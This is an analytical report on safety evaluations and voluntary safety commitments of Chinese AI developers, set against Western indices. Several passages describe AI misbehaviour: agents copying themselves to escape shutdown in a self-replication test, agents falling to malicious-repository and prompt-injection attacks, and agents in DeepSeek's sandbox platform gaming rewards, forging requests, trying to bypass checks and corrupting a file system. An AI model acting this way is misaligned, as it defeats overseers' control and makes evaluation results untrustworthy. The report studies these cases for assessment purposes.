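| Cyber offence | None crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None crossed the yellow line |
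| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result is less conclusive than the others, because Shanghai AI Lab said only that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models and that a firm conclusion would need more detailed study. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

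Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT tested different kinds of cyber risk. Shanghai AI Lab, which gave the green result for cyber offence, tested how far a model could get with hacking exercises and attacks of its own. CAICT, which that same month rated two coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai as high risks, tested whether a model would write harmful code for someone who asked. A model can be too weak to carry out an attack alone and still readily help someone else with one. Its willingness to help is a better measure of the developer's care, because a developer can train a model to refuse.

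The July 2025 results are now weak evidence about current models. The lab included only models available by 10 July 2025, and models have become much more capable since then, as Kimi K3's success in the simulated network attack showed.

### Named results from 2026

The lab updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) lists 13 models, eight of them Chinese, this time including Z.ai's GLM-4.7 along with models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent. The update covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but adds no new results on biology and chemistry. The lab has therefore not published results for GLM on biology and chemistry, where CAISI later found GLM-5.2 weak by American standards.

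Two of the experiments allow a direct comparison of Chinese and American models. One measured whether an agent could break into computer systems in 32 test environments, some with several machines or active defences. A higher score means a more dangerous capability.

The other experiment tested agents that use code from online repositories, some of which were malicious. The researchers recorded how often the attack succeeded, then repeated the test with a short reminder that downloaded code might be unsafe.

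| Model | Autonomous attack score (maximum 1) | Malicious code succeeded, no reminder | Malicious code succeeded, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 86% | 3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 84% | 21% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-max | 0.190 | 94% | 65% |
| ByteDance, Doubao 1.8 | 0.170 | 88% | 83% |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.7 | 0.166 | 93% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 95% | 3% |
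| MiniMax, M2.1 | 0.153 | 82% | 66% |
| ByteDance, Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 89% | 89% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 88% | 87% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0.012 | 94% | 70% |

The Chinese developers do better on the attack scores because their models could do less damage on their own than Claude or GPT-5.2. This may reflect weaker models rather than better safety practice, as may a low Risk Index from Concordia AI.

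These scores are also inconsistent with the text. According to the text, no model got past any of the test's three firewalls, but the table of results lists Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax's model as getting past one each. If the text is right, those three models' scores are about 0.07 too high, though the order of the ten models would stay the same.

The malicious-code results are more informative about safety. Without the reminder, every model did badly, and the American models did no better than the Chinese ones. With the reminder, the attack rarely succeeded against Claude and Gemini and succeeded much less often against GPT-5.2, but it still worked at least 60 percent of the time against every Chinese model.

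With the reminder, Grok did no better than the Chinese models. The results roughly match the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Grok's result also fits the Future of Life Institute's description of inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one". This is only one experiment, but a Chinese state-backed laboratory ran it, and the three leading American developers came out clearly ahead.

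American models did less well in other tests in the update. In the self-replication experiment, an agent had to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. It could escape by setting up a new copy of itself elsewhere. The researchers reported results for the older models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70 percent of runs without extended reasoning and in 40 percent with it. DeepSeek's V3 escaped in 50 percent of runs, and its R1 never did. No Alibaba model escaped in more than 10 percent.

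These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten runs per setting, so small differences mean little. The agents had instructions to keep the service available, and making a copy was the way to succeed. A high figure therefore shows a dangerous ability, and perhaps poor judgement about limits, more than a wish to survive. The gap between DeepSeek's two models shows that a single model's behaviour may not be typical of its developer.

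DeepSeek is missing from the main list of 13 models, but Liu and colleagues tested its V3.2 in a separate experiment on a social network for AI agents. Before the agents had learned anything from the network, 7 of 30 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against V3.2, compared with 1 against MiniMax's M2.1, 11 against a large Qwen3 model and 16 against a smaller one. All four models were Chinese, so the test can't compare countries. It does show that Chinese models vary widely, which a Western index that gives most Chinese companies a D or an F tends to hide.

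Even Shanghai AI Lab's detailed results can't show what a company did before releasing its model. Anyone can download GLM-4.7 and test it, so the lab's tests aren't evidence that Z.ai ran similar ones or would have acted on the results.

### How CAICT compares Chinese and foreign tests

In its November 2025 report, CAICT said that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar methods but focus on different subjects. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT thinks foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests give more weight to whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

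This matches the national standard for generative AI services, which lists 31 risks but not loss of control. It also helps explain how a Chinese model can do well in Chinese evaluations and poorly in foreign ones. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (蒋, 鲁 et al., 2026), a University of Hong Kong evaluation of 28 models that interpret images, found that Chinese models did very well on safety and compliance in Chinese-language settings. Developers have presumably put most effort into the behaviour that their regulator checks.

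CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control gets modest priority because it scores very high on severity but low on the other two. CAICT still recommends monitoring and preparing for it. Someone who expects much more capable AI within a few years could use the same method and give loss of control more priority, because they would rate both its likelihood and the technology's maturity higher.

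Chinese and foreign tests differ less than CAICT's description suggests. CAICT's own coding test looked for malicious use, and Shanghai AI Lab's seven risk areas would be familiar to Western safety researchers. Benchmark 2.0 also brings CAICT's testing closer to the foreign tests. Biological and chemical weapons remain a gap. Concordia AI was surprised that the November report didn't discuss them, since CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance.

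Other Chinese institutions are paying more attention to frontier risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by Yi Zeng, one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, has tested more than 20 leading models and found widespread weaknesses, including in autonomous agents. It also helped lead the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. The report recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. The Future of Life Institute marks companies down for lacking similar measures.

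The World Internet Conference report uses 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It doesn't grade any company, and it warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

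### Sponsorship and anonymity

CAICT works closely with the companies whose models it tests. It wrote *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a report on large-model safety, with Alibaba Cloud and other organisations, and shares the copyright with Alibaba Cloud. In its 2026 governance report, CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their guidance and support. It issued agent security guidelines with Tencent Cloud in March 2026, according to the reference list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

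Shanghai AI Lab has a similar conflict of interest. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the lab's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and achieving technical breakthroughs. Both institutes also help set official standards. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 created in March 2026, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of the vice-chairs.

These ties cast more doubt on favourable results than on unfavourable ones. An institute that wants Chinese AI to succeed might choose easier tests or interpret an uncertain result generously, so a finding of "no red line crossed" calls for some caution. The same institute has little reason to exaggerate how easily Chinese models write attack code or can be tricked by malicious repositories, so the worst findings from CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab are among the more credible evidence against Chinese developers.

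A different problem is that CAICT's results do not name the models tested. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher when attackers tried to induce it. This would count seriously against DeepSeek if the model was DeepSeek's, but it has no bearing on the grades if the model came from a company that no Western index covers. So a Western reviewer who read every CAICT result would have little reason to change the grade of Z.ai or DeepSeek.

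Withholding names also removes the public pressure that seems to make developers respond, since the refusal rates Remler described recovered only after outside tests had exposed them. But companies may volunteer more readily if a bad result won't embarrass them, and CAICT may be freer to publish alarming averages if it doesn't have to accuse a particular firm. CAICT may also tell developers privately what it found, in which case they could fix the faults without any public record.

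A buyer or a foreign government, however, needs evidence about a particular model. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's commentary on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, describes how Beijing and Washington distrust each other's assurances. Beijing sees evaluations based on American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, and Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. Anonymous results from a ministry's think tank are unlikely to persuade Washington, even if the testing was careful.

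The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include CAICT staff, calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Shanghai AI Lab's results, which name the models tested, come fairly close to this standard, apart from the inconsistency over firewalls. CAICT's coding results do not, and they leave the two high-risk models unnamed. CAICT could easily name them, since their weights are already public.

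## Checking the December 2024 commitments against what was done

CAICT also asks developers to describe their own safety work under the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary pledge. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai (then Zhipu) and Alibaba, endorsed it on 24 December 2024 through the AIIA, whose secretariat CAICT runs. Because the pledge is a domestic standard, a company's failure to keep it is stronger evidence of its safety practice than a missing signature on a European code.

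### What the companies promised

The AGORA database of AI policy documents has an English translation of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). There are six commitments:

1. Safety teams and risk management. The company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risks throughout development and deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate precautions with open-source releases.
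2. Testing. Specialists red-team each model (attack it to find its weaknesses) before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data security. The company guards its training data against deliberate contamination, encrypts operational data, controls access to it and prevents models from leaking private information.
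4. Infrastructure security. The company monitors the hardware and software that run its AI, tries regularly to break into its own systems, and prepares a procedure for responding to incidents.
5. Transparency. The company discloses its safety measures and tells the public about its models' capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks.
6. Frontier safety research. The company studies risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and shares its findings.

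The commitments set no deadlines, no minimum number of tests and no penalties, and a company could satisfy the wording with a very small safety team.

The testing commitment overlaps with the self-assessment that Chinese law already requires. The legal duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, but the commitment covers any model a company releases or updates. Read literally, the commitment obliges DeepSeek to red-team the weights it publishes for users abroad.

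Four of the signatories are start-ups that develop large models: DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. Seven are large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent and 360. The others are the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm, and the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary).

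The English list of signatories translates some company names literally and gives others in their legal form. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". A reviewer who searches the page for "DeepSeek" will find nothing and could easily conclude that the company never signed.

Moonshot is the most notable developer that did not sign the commitments. StepFun, another start-up, did not sign either, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a scientists' statement in July 2025 calling for safety assurances from frontier developers.

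Nobody can enforce the pledge, but companies have some reason to take it seriously. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the promises carry particular weight because the ministry behind CAICT and the AIIA backs them. An earlier AIIA pledge and recommendations from AIIA working groups laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A signatory might reasonably expect some of the 2024 promises to become law too.

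### How the Seoul commitments differ

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, which brought the total to 20. CAICT still counted 20 signatories in September 2025, so DeepSeek and Alibaba had not joined by then. The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer cautions that the companies that stayed out weren't necessarily uninterested.

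The table compares the two texts. For the Seoul commitments, it uses accounts by Singer, MLex and Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

| Subject | December 2024 commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | A safety leader, a specialist team and risk management over the whole life cycle | Risk assessment at every stage of the life cycle, under a published safety framework |
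| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Red-teaming for severe threats, and continued investment in evaluation |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| Reaching a limit | General procedures for reducing risk | Measures to stay below the thresholds and, in extreme cases, no development or deployment |
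| Data and infrastructure | Two detailed commitments | Less detail |
| Open-source releases | Appropriate safety measures | No specific promise |
| Transparency | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Capabilities, limitations and the safety framework |
| Research | Frontier safety, and AI that helps with social problems | Much the same |

Singer emphasises the similarities and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. He goes too far when he says that both groups promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Chinese commitment on testing doesn't mention severe threats, and a company could fulfil it by checking how reliably its model answers medical and legal questions.

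*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) is another account that makes the Chinese promise sound stronger than it is. It quotes the signatories as promising "continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", including alignment checks. Those words are not in the English text of the December commitments or in the bilingual text that CAICT published in July 2025. The companies promised to manage risk throughout the life cycle, but they promised red-teaming only before a release or an update.

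The Seoul and December commitments differ mainly in what a company must do after a bad test result. Suppose red-teamers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A company that had carried out the Seoul commitments would already have decided whether this risk was intolerable and what to do about it, and might have to shelve the model. Under the December commitments, the company would need some procedure for reducing the risk, but it could still release the model without clearly breaking its word.

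The "baselines" in the commitment on risk management could narrow this gap, depending on how a company interprets the word. A baseline (基线) might be a minimum standard of security or a limit on acceptable danger. CAICT's governance report of January 2026 uses almost the same Chinese term for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as a four-level scale that permits deployment only at medium risk or below. CAICT therefore seems to accept that a baseline can work like a Seoul threshold, though it didn't require companies to set one that does.

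Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI. Zhang and colleagues argue that thresholds would fit well into China's emergency management system, whose first two phases are prevention and early warning. A developer would set danger levels in advance and test its models regularly to see how close they had come. If that is right, the Chinese pledge lacks thresholds more because of policy than because of incompatible traditions.

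Signing the Seoul text hasn't guaranteed compliance either. The organisers expected signatories to publish frameworks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 had failed to do so, including all three Chinese companies and five of the other 17.

A low mark for having no framework indicates a broken commitment only if the company promised to publish one. Z.ai explicitly promised to do so, but whether it has since published something that qualifies is disputed. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise, though their lack of a framework may still reflect weak risk management.

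Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder than checking whether it has one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) describes some Western companies' frameworks as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' own survey answers, and says the extent of implementation is unclear for others. Evidence about the Chinese pledge has the same weakness, since most of it comes from the companies.

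### CAICT's follow-up and the July 2025 revision

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were implementing the commitments, including details such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and cited two Western safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This pointed signatories to a more demanding kind of risk plan, though they hadn't promised to write one.

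The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) published a revised version of the commitments on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) leaves the first five commitments essentially the same, changes the sixth, on frontier research, and adds a seventh, on international cooperation.

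The revised research commitment adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI noted that the text doesn't define these risks. At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the drafters probably had such dangers in mind. But a company could interpret "frontier fields" much more narrowly.

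The July revision also dropped the companies' December commitment to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the December text came to addressing loss of control. The July text does not mention agents or robots. It is therefore stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, even though it was launched at the conference's first plenary devoted explicitly to AI safety.

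CAICT and the AIIA launched a website for the commitments at about the same time. It listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. None of them is a leading developer of large language models. Moonshot was still missing, and CAICT's count of signatories remained at 22 in January 2026.

The website also summarises 43 practices for carrying out the six original commitments. According to CAICT's governance report, 18 companies contributed, and the practices cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and of little help in understanding individual companies' practices. They show that companies responded to CAICT, but a reviewer couldn't use them to change any company's grade.

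CAICT's report is a little more specific about some signatories:

- Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for weaknesses.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it.
- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks.
- Alibaba has a body for AI safety governance and sets out compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property across a product's life cycle.

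The report describes no safety practice at DeepSeek or Z.ai. It does warn that the people responsible for AI safety at large companies usually work in one business department and struggle to influence the rest of the company. So a company can keep its promise to set up a safety team without giving that team much power over releases.

Nobody appears to have checked the companies' accounts independently. In July 2025, CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Six months later, its report still described testing as something the industry could do in future, partly to check that companies' disclosures are true. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference report called for ways to check, compare and track safety commitments over time. Its contributors include staff from CAICT and several signatories, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, so some of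 the people behind the pledge evidently agree that it needs better verification.

CnAISDA is unlikely to provide that verification soon. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary by Elmgren, Singer and Guest in AI Frontiers. CAICT has the staff and the test data, but it has close ties to the companies it would be checking.

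The most informative disclosures since then have come from outside this process. They include Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and the assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. As far as the public record shows, neither was made at CAICT's request.

### Did DeepSeek skip a second round?

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek and some other key companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the July 2025 version. If this were true, it would suggest that DeepSeek had backed away from a pledge within seven months.

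A reader's comment called the article highly misleading. The commenter said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which was why no company had signed it yet. The commenter added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments.

The signatory list does not support the charge against DeepSeek. Concordia AI reported in July 2025 that the five new companies had joined the original 17 on the website, and DeepSeek was one of those 17. The July text does not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or any other company, because the members of CnAISDA launched it in their own name.

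CAICT counts all 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 document and discusses the July framework separately. Zhang and colleagues instead say that the five newcomers signed the updated commitments, which would mean there was a second round of signing that DeepSeek might have missed. CAICT's version is more likely to be right because CAICT runs the list.

The July document is a complete set of seven commitments, not a work plan as the commenter thought. The plan is a short passage in CAICT's announcement about helping the existing signatories put the framework into practice. That passage still fits the commenter's broader point. CAICT apparently expected the companies to move on to implementation and didn't ask them to sign again.

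The claim that DeepSeek disclosed its practices is plausible but unproven. CAICT says in its report that 18 companies took part, but doesn't name them. If all 18 were signatories, at most five were newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 took part. DeepSeek was probably one of them, but up to four of the original companies may not have taken part.

Evaluators should not mark DeepSeek down for refusing to sign in July 2025, or give it much credit for a disclosure that can't be traced to it.

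### A checklist for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

For each of the six original commitments, the table lists evidence that would show a company had kept it, and how much of that evidence is public for each company. "Against" means the clearest public evidence suggests the company did not keep the commitment.

| Commitment | Evidence that would show it | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
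| Safety teams and risk management | A named leader, a team with a say over releases, and written baselines | Very little | Some | Some |
| Testing | A dated red-team report on the version that the company released | Some | Some | Very little |
| Data security | An outside audit of how the company protects training and user data | Against | Mixed | Some |
| Infrastructure security | Results of penetration tests, a security contact and reports on past incidents | Against | Some | Some |
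| Transparency | Model documents that cover risks as well as capabilities | Some | Some | Some |
| Frontier safety research | Published research on severe or novel risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On risk management, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, but gave DeepSeek none. Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights is better evidence of risk management than having a safety team, because the company acted at some commercial cost. It is also the clearest example from any of the three companies of acting on the promise about open-source releases. A written baseline would show whether Z.ai was following a rule it will also apply to its next model or making an exception for this one.

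There is little evidence on testing, but the companies may still be doing it. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities but never published the results. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek's low marks for testing are partly due to not publishing its results. Concordia AI's published assessment adds some evidence, but it probably came too late to count as testing before release.

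Z.ai says it released the same version of GLM-5 that it had evaluated, which is close to what it promised, but the only public evidence is the company's own statement. Z.ai also admits that it commissioned no outside tests. This doesn't break the December commitment, which allows a company to use its own specialists. A Western index can reasonably apply a stricter standard, but Z.ai didn't accept that standard in the Chinese pledge.

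There is little public evidence of red-teaming by Alibaba beyond the self-assessment that Chinese law requires for its services. CAICT found that at least five Qwen coding models carried medium or high risk, which suggests that any testing was not very effective. The finding doesn't show whether Alibaba red-teamed the models, since a company can do so and still release a model with serious faults.

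Outsiders usually learn about data and infrastructure security when something goes wrong, so a clean record is hard to interpret. In DeepSeek's case, researchers found an exposed database in January 2025, about a month after the company had promised to encrypt operational data and restrict access to authorised users. A month is a short time to set up new procedures, but leaving users' chats open to anyone on the internet is a failure by any standard, Chinese or Western. DeepSeek closed the hole quickly, but it had no security contact, which was a basic gap in the incident response it had promised.

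The main finding against Z.ai is that its Qingyan app collected more personal information than users had authorised, but the commitment covers protecting data a company already holds and does not specifically address excessive collection. On infrastructure, the Future of Life Institute has praised Z.ai's arrangements for responding to incidents, though this praise again rests largely on what the company reported.

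Alibaba's handling of its experimental agent ROME is a rare public example of incident response. The monitoring worked at least once, and the company disclosed the incident.

On transparency, all three describe their models' capabilities much more fully than their risks. In Stanford's index, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored far better on basic model information than on risks. Foreign criteria alone can't explain the low risk scores, because the December commitment explicitly covers risks. Z.ai has been more willing to answer questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that Z.ai returned the Institute's survey for the Summer 2025 edition, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. Z.ai answered again in 2026.

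The research commitment is the easiest to meet because it is worded so broadly that almost any published safety paper would count. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method in which two strong models debate each other so that a weaker model can learn to supervise them. The paper appeared too soon after the pledge to be a result of it, but it shows that Alibaba works on controlling models more capable than their supervisors. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking by agents. Z.ai staff helped write guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models. None of this shows that the research influences what the companies release.

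The table omits the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, because no company is known to have signed it. Alibaba Cloud's work on the World Internet Conference report would count towards it. DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among the report's contributors, but Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute would also count.

CAICT could probably fill many of the gaps in this table. In early 2025 it asked every signatory about its safety team and evaluation data, and the 18 companies that responded presumably told it more than is in the website's short summaries. With the companies' consent, it could publish each response under the company's name, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Western reviewers would then have to judge what DeepSeek and Alibaba said they were doing, instead of relying only on the absence of an English document.

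## Collecting what the companies disclose, in Chinese and in English

CAICT probably knows more about the signatories' safety work than it has published. Other graders have to piece together what DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba does from technical reports, journal papers, Chinese announcements, investor documents and survey answers. A poor or careless search can make a company look worse than it is, or give it credit for a document that nobody has seen.

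### A search procedure

1. Collect every name the company uses. Z.ai is Zhipu in older English sources, 智谱 in Chinese and Knowledge Atlas Technology on the Hong Kong stock exchange. DeepSeek is 深度求索, Alibaba Cloud is 阿里云 and Qwen is 通义千问.
2. Fix the version of the model. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index looks at GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max for Risk Assessment, but its benchmark scores are for GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max. Evidence about one version may not hold for the next.
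3. Read the technical report or model card, then look for later versions of the same paper and for supplementary files.
4. Go through the company's engineering papers, including those that don't mention safety in the title.
5. Repeat the search in Chinese, on the company's own site and in the technology press. Because 安全 is such a broad word, it helps to use narrower terms such as 安全评估 (safety assessment), 红队测试 (red-team testing) and 失控 (loss of control).
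6. Check stock-exchange filings and the published answers to index surveys.
7. Write down the failed searches, with the date and language of each. "No framework found in English by 3 June" is a much weaker claim than "no framework exists".

The channels differ in what they can prove and in how much an English-only search loses.

| Channel | What it can prove | What it can't prove | What an English-only search misses |
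|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports and model cards | Which tests the developer chose to report for a particular model | That it ran no others | Little, since all three companies write their main reports in English |
| Peer-reviewed papers | That referees examined the methods | That the tests came before the release | Little |
| Chinese policies and announcements | What the company promises, and who runs a team | That staff follow the policy | Most of it |
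| Stock-exchange filings | Legal structure, and the risks the company admits to investors | How a model behaves | Little for Hong Kong listings, which publish in both languages |
| Answers to index surveys | What the company will state on the record | That the statement is true | Nothing, if the index prints the answers |
| Regulatory filings | That a service completed the procedure | How well it did, because outsiders can't read the file | The official notices and lists |

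Investor documents deserve more attention than they usually get, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. Z.ai and Alibaba have to produce them, but DeepSeek is privately held and has no such filings. These documents cover risks to the business, so they might mention a privacy investigation but are unlikely to report how often a model helps someone make a pathogen.

Concordia AI's English newsletter is useful for finding Chinese developments, but its items are no substitute for the original documents, which can make narrower claims.

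For most companies the technical report remains the main source. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute counted how many pages each developer had published about the safety of its flagship model:

| Developer and model | Length of document | Pages on safety evaluations | Pages on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 10.5 | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 |
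| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu), GLM-4 | 12.5 | 1 | none |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | none | none |
| xAI, Grok 3 | no model card found | none | none |

The count is crude because GLM-4's report dates from 2024, Anthropic's document covers two models, and a page of vague assurances counts as much as a page of results. Still, the differences are large. The Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for R1 or GLM-4 in any of the four areas it tracked: biology and chemistry, cyber offence, AI research, and scheming. It also found none for Grok 3, so the omission wasn't unique to Chinese developers.

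A survey can reveal facts that a company left out of its reports. The Institute's 2026 survey had 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on models used inside the company and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the Index began.

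A company's failure to return the survey is weak evidence of poor safety practice. Anthropic didn't return the Summer 2025 survey and still led that edition, presumably because reviewers had its 122-page system card to read. Not replying hurts DeepSeek and Alibaba more because reviewers have so little else to read about them. When a company does reply, an admission that makes it look bad deserves more trust than a claim that flatters it.

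### DeepSeek

The assessment of R1 depends heavily on which version of its paper a reviewer reads. The 22-page preprint of January 2025 contained nothing on safety evaluations. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues. This version includes a statement on ethics and safety, and a safety report in the supplementary material.

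In that material, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said an additional risk-control system improved it. DeepSeek also warned that R1's stronger reasoning could make dangerous instructions more workable if someone jailbroke the model, and that further training could remove the protections from a public copy. *Nature*'s news report said the team had added details about safety in response to referees' comments, so peer review apparently led DeepSeek to disclose more than the Institute's surveys have.

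The supplement is evidence that DeepSeek tested R1, but it came about eight months after the company released the weights, so it can't show that the tests influenced the release. Most of the tests measured harmful content. They don't establish how much the model could help a determined attacker, so they would fill only a small part of the empty column that the Institute recorded for R1.

DeepSeek did not do such reporting regularly. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the company did not appear to have done any safety testing beforehand. But DeepSeek reportedly ran unpublished tests on earlier models, so it may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results.

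The technical report for the next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has chapters on architecture, infrastructure, pre-training and post-training, but none on safety. Its evaluation sections cover standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents. The company wrote the report in English for specialists around the world, so a language barrier can't explain the lack of a safety chapter.

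DeepSeek's most informative safety disclosure of 2026 is in a paper about computing infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands and edit files. Software then scores the result, for example by checking whether the agent's code passes tests, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that finds a leaked answer can score as well as one that solves the problem, so training may reward cheating. One unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes a day, which gives agents many chances to find a loophole.

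Huang and colleagues report that agents found quite a few:

- They searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers.
- They tried to forge user requests by sending messages directly to the platform's internal communication channels.
- They tried to overwrite the program that runs their commands, so that they could avoid checks or insert commands of their own.
- They scanned the network for sites they could reach and downloaded existing code that already did what the task required.

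DeepSeek responded mainly with access controls. It restricts the files and internal channels an agent can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox, and blocks network traffic to any destination the task doesn't need. It also uses separate accounts for the agents that build training environments and those that later work in them, and removes leftover data in between so that the answers don't carry over.

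Even after DeepSeek introduced the file restrictions, one agent tried to access a protected file by swapping its contents with those of another file. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other failures were accidents, such as when an agent crashed its own system during a hacking exercise by running the attack there instead of on the target machine.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking an agent's final output can't reliably show whether it solved the task as intended, and that their controls are no general defence against destructive behaviour. They give no figures for how often agents cheated or how much the controls helped. The paper's experiments measure speed and memory use instead.

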